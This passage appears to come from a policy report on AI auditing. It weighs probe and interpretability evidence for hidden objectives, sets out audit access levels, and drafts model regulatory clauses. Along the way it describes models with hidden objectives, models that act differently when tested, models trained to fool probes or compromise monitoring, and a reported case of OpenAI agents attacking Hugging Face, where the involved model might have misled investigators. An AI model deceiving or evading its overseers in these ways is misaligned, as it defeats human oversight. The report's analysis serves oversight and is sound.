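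Doubt about whether the probe transfers weakens an alarm less. If the probe flags the model, the chance of a hidden objective rises to about 91% when the probe is sure to transfer and 86% when there is a 40% chance that it doesn't. The difference is small because a probe that fails in this way rarely raises an alarm. If a failing probe instead flagged 30% of all models, an alarm would raise the probability only to about 38%, though that would still be a good reason to investigate.

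Nobody has measured a figure like the 40%, so the percentages aren't estimates for any real model. However, the limit of 2.5 doesn't depend on the inspector's starting probability of 10%.

### Four ways to limit the weight

A regulator or a developer could use several rules to stop a clean result from counting for too much:

| Rule | Effect in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use internal evidence only as corroboration | A clean result can't establish that the model has no hidden objective | Little help when the other evidence is weak |
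| Cap the weight according to validation | A clean result divides the odds by at most 2.5, which leaves at least 4.3% | The validation may be unrealistic |
| Let it raise concern but not lower it | An alarm raises the probability to 86%, and a clean result leaves it at 10% | Developers have less reason to look |
| Discount methods that fail together | A second clean probe lowers 4.6% only to 4.3%, and not to 2.0% | Somebody must find out what the methods share |

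It is sensible to use an unproven method to corroborate other evidence. Clymer and colleagues treat arguments in their weakest category this way, as evidence that needs stronger arguments beside it. The rule works well if the company can show that its controls would stop the model anyway. It helps less where people most want evidence from inside the model, such as when a model recognises tests and might behave differently in real use.

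Capping the factor by which a clean result can raise the odds that a model is safe would require evidence about how often the method fails. Outsiders could train 20 models with different hidden objectives and mix them with ordinary ones, without telling the developer which were which. If the method missed the hidden objective in 8 of the 20, the estimated failure rate would be 40% and the cap would be 1/0.4, or 2.5. Success on all 20 would still leave some doubt, because a method that fails on 14% of such models would get that result about one time in 20. A cautious regulator might then set the cap at 1/0.14, or about 7. Without validation, the cap should be close to 1, so a clean result would hardly count.

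Under the rule that internal evidence may only raise concern, an alarm counts against a system's safety, but a clean result does not count in its favour. The monitoring in Anthropic's sketch partly follows this rule, because it ends the session when it detects a feature of high concern.

A rule that counts alarms against a model but gives no credit for their absence is inconsistent as a description of what to believe. If an alarm would raise the probability of a hidden objective, its absence must lower that probability at least slightly. The rule can still be a good basis for decisions when false reassurance would do far more harm than an unnecessary investigation. But a developer may choose not to inspect its model if the results can only weaken its safety case, so the rule suits compulsory inspections better than voluntary ones.

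The discount for shared failures matters when a company reports several clean results. Two probes that fail for unrelated reasons would together lower the probability to about 2.0%. If both were trained on the same staged examples and fail on the same models, the second adds almost no evidence. Similarly, the reviewers of DeepMind's case noticed that its stealth tests were less independent than a reader would assume from their number.

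The most defensible rule for clean results is to combine the discount with a cap tied to validation. Like the corroboration rule, this gives an untested method almost no weight, but it lets that weight grow as evidence about the method improves. Alarms should lead to an investigation whatever the cap.

Under a fixed cap, regulators would eventually undervalue good evidence. Suppose a regulator wrote the cap of 2.5 into a rule, and researchers later developed a method with only a 2% chance of not transferring. A clean result would then justify a probability of about 0.8%, but the rule would keep it at 4.3%. That might delay a safe and useful model, and developers would have little reason to improve their methods further.

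Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases partly because precise rules can become outdated and lock in poor practices. Clymer and colleagues nevertheless recommend turning safety arguments into fixed standards where possible, since these are more objective and make it easier to hold developers to account. An adjustable cap would be a compromise, but developers and regulators would have to argue about the validation each time.

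It is unclear whether any regulator has adopted a limit specifically for internal evidence. The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice is only a general precaution. OpenAI relies on judgement to decide whether safeguards are sufficient. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a process in which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it sought "more evidence of alignment". The phrase doesn't specify what kind of evidence would be enough, or how much a clean internal result would count.

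### Can a safety case itself create false assurance?

Limiting the weight of interpretability evidence won't help much if the safety case as a whole is a formality. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn about "paper safety", where a badly made case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They don't think this is inevitable, and they acknowledge that many tests in the AI literature are rigorous. But they are concerned that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it.

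In aviation, engineers argue that an engine is safe because they made careful decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Testing is only one part of that argument. Many AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and rely on tests having found nothing wrong. A clean probe result at that stage has the same weakness, since it is another test that found nothing.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and two colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risks throughout development. All three work in or alongside the field whose methods they recommend, which may incline them to think well of it. But Buhl and colleagues report that critics within that field have also complained about a false sense of assurance. They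 found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that an independent group should write a "risk case" against the system for regulators to read beside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from an official review of the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod MR2. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't settle whether risk cases would help with AI. The reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote three similar counterarguments and found them useful for exposing weak assumptions, including that human oversight would be effective.

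To follow Feakins and colleagues' advice, developers would inspect a model's internals throughout training as well as at the end. They might then notice when a feature related to deception first appears, and change the training data or method that produced it. They would have to avoid training the model directly to keep that feature inactive, because the model might learn to deceive without activating it, and later inspections would not detect the deception.

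## How can a requirement be written to resist box-ticking?

A requirement is harder to reduce to box-ticking if a firm can fail it. The firm must make a specific claim, someone else must test that claim, and a bad result must have consequences for the firm. Few laws or standards on explanation meet all three conditions. Each rule below responds to a known failure, but firms can still find ways around all of them.

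| Known failure | Design rule |
|---|---|
| Article 86 of the AI Act leaves unclear how much of the model a bank must explain | Name the claim and its audience |
| US car lenders gave reasons without validating how they selected them | Require a measured error, on cases the firm did not choose |
| A bank can change the reason for a refusal by changing the reference applicant | Let someone else choose the method or the test |
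| The EU Code gives evaluators access to activations only "as appropriate" | Give the tester the access the test needs |
| A clean result means little if nobody knows how often the method fails | Require reports of failed and inconclusive tests |
| Written reasoning became less informative from one OpenAI model to the next | Let evidence expire when the model changes |
| Article 86 has no EU-wide fine for misleading an applicant | Attach a consequence to failure |

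### Name the claim and its audience

Laws often require an explanation without stating what the recipient should be able to do with it. Górski describes research in which lawyers saw the passages that had most influenced a model's classification of a text and were unsure what to make of them. A legislator could instead require an explanation that lets an applicant tell which entries in her file to check. Researchers could test this by asking applicants.

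AI Verify, a voluntary testing scheme that Singapore launched in May 2022, breaks 11 principles into items that a company can check. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* describes the scheme as part of a light-touch approach to regulation. For each principle, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists a desired outcome, the steps towards it, and the documents or measurements that would show the company took those steps. The company marks on this questionnaire which steps it has completed. A software toolkit adds technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability.

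Outsiders can repeat the robustness tests, such as those using corrupted images, but the explainability tests are weaker. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists SHAP, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects. These methods produce explanations but don't test whether they are faithful. The company being tested also supplies the model and the data, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) allows it to assess itself. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem*, a vendor's guide, the scheme gives no pass or fail grades.

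A bank could therefore probably complete the explainability items with SHAP charts that nobody had checked against its model. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* still says companies can use the results to build trust. The scheme can help a company that wants to find its own weaknesses, but it gives outsiders little protection if the company doesn't want to find them.

Even when claims are precise, a company may choose the ones that are easiest to support. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit of one product can still mislead people about the company. For example, auditors might approve a public chatbot while the company's staff use a riskier internal version with wider permissions.

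### Measure the error on cases the firm did not choose

A law can require firms both to explain their systems' decisions and to measure how often those explanations fall short. In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) proposes a score for this and applies it to a fraud-detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day. On the day of a regulatory audit, 23% of the system's decisions had explanations below the required quality. The figure was 62% for transactions above $10,000, which carried the highest regulatory risk.

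The score has serious weaknesses. It combines how much of a prediction the top few inputs account for, how far SHAP and LIME agree, and how stable explanations are over time. An explanation that was wrong in the same way every time could do well on all three. Pathak also set the acceptable limit at 25%, so the system was still within it when it failed its audit. This is one researcher's own case study, but it illustrates why a firm shouldn't set its own pass mark.

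A deletion test, which changes the inputs cited in an explanation, would be a better measure. The examiner should also choose the cases, because the bank can pick easy ones. She could draw them at random from all the bank's refusals and report the errors separately for groups such as recent immigrants.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier models to use private tests that companies promise not to view, keep or train on. Auditors could add marker data to the tests to check later whether a company had broken this promise. But they would have to keep writing new tests as old ones leaked, and the tests might not resemble real use.

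### Who chooses the test, and who pays?

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria instead of checking results that the company selected. Auditors could then widen an inquiry if they found something unexpected. But two auditors may test different things, which makes companies harder to compare.

A company may still choose its auditor even if it can't choose the test. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but recognise that an auditor may still hope for future work. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. That limit may be hard to keep with so few frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues include several people who work for organisations that assess AI systems, and those organisations could benefit from more auditing.

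In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill that would require a state agency to certify independent verifiers by January 2028. Certification could exclude incompetent testers, but it wouldn't settle who pays them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

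Independent experts are also scarce. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should check companies' safety claims, have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule that excluded everyone with ties to a frontier AI company could leave too few qualified auditors.

### How much access does a tester need?

The EU Code of Practice accepts three standards for "appropriate" access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) match each standard to a level of access. They think "best practice" currently means evaluators can question the model and read its outputs. The "state of the art" adds limited access to the model's internals, and "more innovative" processes add full white-box access, including the ability to retrain the model.

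Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lowest level of access might suit minor updates and low-risk models, and white-box access might suit models with much greater capabilities than earlier ones. But someone would have to judge the size of that change before the evaluator had the access that would help measure it. Evaluators also need time. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

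Brundage and colleagues link what an audit can establish to the access auditors have. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

| Level | Typical access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs, output probabilities and written reasoning | Abilities that are hard to elicit; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
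| 2 | Some access to internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | White-box access to all models, training data and internal decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

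They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. An evaluator with white-box access could also leak the company's trade secrets or misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards. Secure software can let evaluators run tests without copying the weights, but one such system, tried with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, has so far handled only small models that aren't in commercial use. Even with access, evaluators have no method that could rule out a hidden objective.

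### What should happen after the test?

A company could run ten tests and publish the one that went well. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before seeing any results. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. But the proposal also lets companies fix problems before auditors publish, so the public might read about the repaired system without learning that it had initially failed.

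Brundage and colleagues would also have each certificate state the model version, safeguards and form of deployment it covers, and downgrade it automatically when these change significantly. There is no agreed definition of a significant change. A strict rule could make auditors waste time on trivial updates, while a lax one would let a company add a powerful new tool while keeping its old certificate. Evidence can also become outdated when only the data change. In the fraud system, the share of poor explanations rose by about 0.8 percentage points a week, which Pathak attributes partly to shifts in the data. A certificate for explanations therefore also needs an expiry date.

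Finally, someone must be able to act on a failure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a US proposal under which CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, would carry out compulsory evaluations of models before their release. The centre couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without its findings. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports compulsory vetting, puts the centre's budget at $15 million. At $1 million each, 15 level 2 audits a year would use the whole budget.

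Penalties are of limited use if nobody can detect a breach. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Harsh penalties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A milder consequence is to bar a company from relying on any claim it fails to support.

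### A certificate for evidence from inside a model

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that applies several of these rules to evidence from a model's internals. Suppose a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Alongside ordinary test results, the developer would supply three kinds of evidence:

- A probe predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt asks for such help. It must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on cases that the developer hasn't used.
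- Activation patching identifies parts of the model that cause it to refuse. Disabling them must reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the relevant internal structure emerged during that training.

An independent body would set these minimum scores. A verifier would then repeat the work in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights and training data hidden. The two sides would agree on a computing budget in advance, such as one day on a single high-end chip. The verifier would publish a report even if it reproduced only some or none of the results.

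Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit in its documents for the EU AI Act. The certificate would list the probe's AUROC, the size of the patching effect and a digital fingerprint of the enclave.

The pilot is still a proposal. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching in secure enclaves is still prohibitively expensive for models with more than 405 billion parameters. Companies may also be unwilling to share the version of a model from before safety training, because competitors could benefit if it leaked.

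### Would the certificate become a box to tick?

Seth and Sankarapu warn that people may mistake a successful replication of a probe result for proof of the property itself. A developer could also train a model to give the probe a clear signal that plays no part in making the model safe. They combine three kinds of evidence because all three would be harder for a developer to fake.

The proposal is also limited to claims that a verifier can settle using test cases it controls. Such tests can show whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether it has a hidden objective, so the certificate would leave out the kind of claim that motivated the proposal.

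The minimum AUROC has a similar problem. Seth and Sankarapu base it on research into probes for deception, but the probe in their example recognises requests for help with weapons. Nobody has shown that 0.95 is a demanding score for that task. The verifier would also follow the developer's published code, so it could accurately repeat a badly designed test. The enclave's fingerprint would help to show what ran, but not whether it was the right test.

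If regulators treated the scores as proof of safety, the certificate would probably become a box to tick. It would still be harder to get through paperwork alone than a company's own declaration, because outsiders would set the minimum scores and publish failures. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring the certificate to state which claims it doesn't cover and when it expires, and by limiting how much a clean result counts.

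### Justification instead of explanation

A legislator could instead require the decision-maker to show that a decision was lawful and well-founded, whatever the model computed. Górski compares a bank to a judge, who must set out the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired as she reached a verdict. If she consults an expert, she can't justify her ruling just by saying that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that uses an outside credit score should have a similar duty to justify its decision.

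A bank might tell an applicant that her debt payments take up 45% of her income, that its limit is 40%, and that borrowers above this limit have defaulted much more often. She could challenge the figure, the limit or the evidence without knowing anything about machine learning. The bank would also have to defend its use of a factor such as age. According to Górski, Berlin's data-protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

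The main weakness is that a justification can hide the real basis for the model's output. Górski cites US courts that accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, when the decision had a separate rationale. His own proposal reduces this risk by keeping the technical explanation alongside the justification.

Górski expects that language models could turn a case file into a "seemingly convincing" justification, and a bank could then produce thousands of these at little cost. He hopes to constrain the models with rules written by experts, but this is still future research.

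An examiner could test a bank's justifications for consistency. If the bank says it refused an applicant because her debt payments exceeded 40% of her income, the examiner could check how many applicants above that limit the bank approved. If it approved many, the limit can't be the whole reason. This test needs only the bank's records, but a bank could pass it by choosing grounds that happen to fit most of its refusals.

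For a frontier model, a duty of justification in effect requires a safety case. A developer can't show that a release was well-founded without evidence about how the model will behave, so it still has to test the model.

### Illustration: a clause on loan refusals

Both versions of this clause are invented. A weak version might read:

> A lender must give the applicant a clear and meaningful explanation of any automated refusal.

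A bank could comply by running SHAP, matching the top inputs to standard phrases and sending a letter. Regulation B's list of insufficient reasons would rule out the vaguest letters, but not one that named the wrong factor. The bank could also have an employee approve each refusal and argue that the decision wasn't automated.

A stronger version might read:

> (1) A lender that refuses credit must name every factor that would have led to approval if that factor alone had been at its reference value. If no single factor would have, the lender must name every pair that would. If no pair would have, it must name the four factors that counted most against the applicant when reset one at a time. (2) The supervisor decides how to group data into factors and sets the reference values. (3) For each factor, the lender must state the information it used and why that factor is relevant to repayment.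 (4) A person must decide any application unlike those the lender has tested its model on. (5) Every year, and before the lender changes its model or the groups it serves, an examiner appointed by the supervisor must check 300 refusals drawn at random. The lender must let the examiner query the model, and the examiner must publish all results, including inconclusive ones. (6) If more than six of the 300 refusal letters are wrong, the lender must correct its letters, reconsider the affected applicants and stop refusing people on the basis of the model until it passes.

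If the bank refuses people who have both a missed payment and a short credit history, its letter must now name both, so it can no longer hide one by choosing a convenient reference applicant. Paragraph 4 applies NIST's principle that a system should recognise the limits of its knowledge.

The limit of six errors allows for some bad luck in the sample. A lender with errors in 1% of its letters would pass about 97% of the time, while one with errors in 4% would fail about 96% of the time. With 40 factors, checking every factor and pair takes at most 820 queries per refusal, which a computer can do easily. A thousand separate variables would make almost 500,000 pairs, so the supervisor's grouping of variables into factors greatly reduces the number of queries. A bank with a points table could pass with very little work, which gives lenders a reason to use readable models without forcing them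 to.

A bank could still game this clause. It would know the reference values, so it could build a model that behaves differently when a file contains them. The examiner should also try nearby values for this reason. The bank could also discourage weak applicants before they apply, so that it never has to refuse them. It would probably respond to paragraph 3 with standard sentences about why debt matters.

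The supervisor would need enough staff to examine every lender, and a small lender might stop using a useful model to avoid the cost. Resetting one factor at a time can also create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 15-year credit history. The supervisor would have to exclude these combinations, and lenders would argue about which ones were impossible.

### Illustration: a clause on internal evidence for a frontier model

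This clause is also invented. A weak version might read:

> Where appropriate, a developer must use interpretability methods to verify that its model has no hidden objectives, and must document the results.

A developer could decide that no method was appropriate. Or it could run one probe, get no alarm and write that it had found no hidden objectives. Officials might then believe the developer had verified that there were none, which no current method can establish.

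A stronger version might read:

> 1. A developer that relies on evidence from a model's internals must state the claim it supports, the version of the model and the setting in which people will use it.
> 2. The regulator must appoint an evaluator and pay it from a levy on all frontier developers. The evaluator chooses the tests.
> 3. The developer must give the evaluator secure access to the weights and activations for at least 20 working days.
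> 4. The evaluator must train 20 copies of the model to pursue different hidden objectives, mix them with ordinary copies and try the method on them all. The developer must not know which copies are which, and must report the rates of misses and false alarms beside any clean result.
> 5. The evaluator must register each test in advance and report every result to the regulator, including failed and inconclusive ones.
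> 6. The evidence expires after a year, or earlier if the developer changes the model's weights, tools, safeguards or permissions, unless the evaluator finds the change immaterial.
> 7. If the developer refuses access, the evidence expires or nobody can explain an alarm, the developer must assume that the claim is false. It may then use the model only with safeguards that would be sufficient if the claim were false.

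Under this version, a developer would have to plan for the evaluation well before release and report the method's failures alongside any clean result. Paragraph 7 might require the developer to remove the model's internet access, for example, or have people approve its actions, but it wouldn't automatically ban the model.

A developer could most easily avoid the clause by not relying on internal evidence. It could inspect its model privately, find something worrying and base its safety case on behavioural tests alone. The regulator could require developers to report such findings, but this might discourage them from looking. Compulsory inspection would stop developers from choosing not to look, but it would force them all to pay for methods that may not work on their models.

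A developer could also train its model to look harmless to the methods that evaluators are known to use. The planted objectives wouldn't reveal this if the evaluator had trained them into a model in a way that made them easy to detect. The evaluator would need several methods, including some kept secret, but the secrecy would make its findings harder for others to check.

An evaluation with this much access might cost close to the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for level 3, and few organisations could carry it out. The regulator could limit the clause to the most capable models, but it would first need to know how capable each model was.
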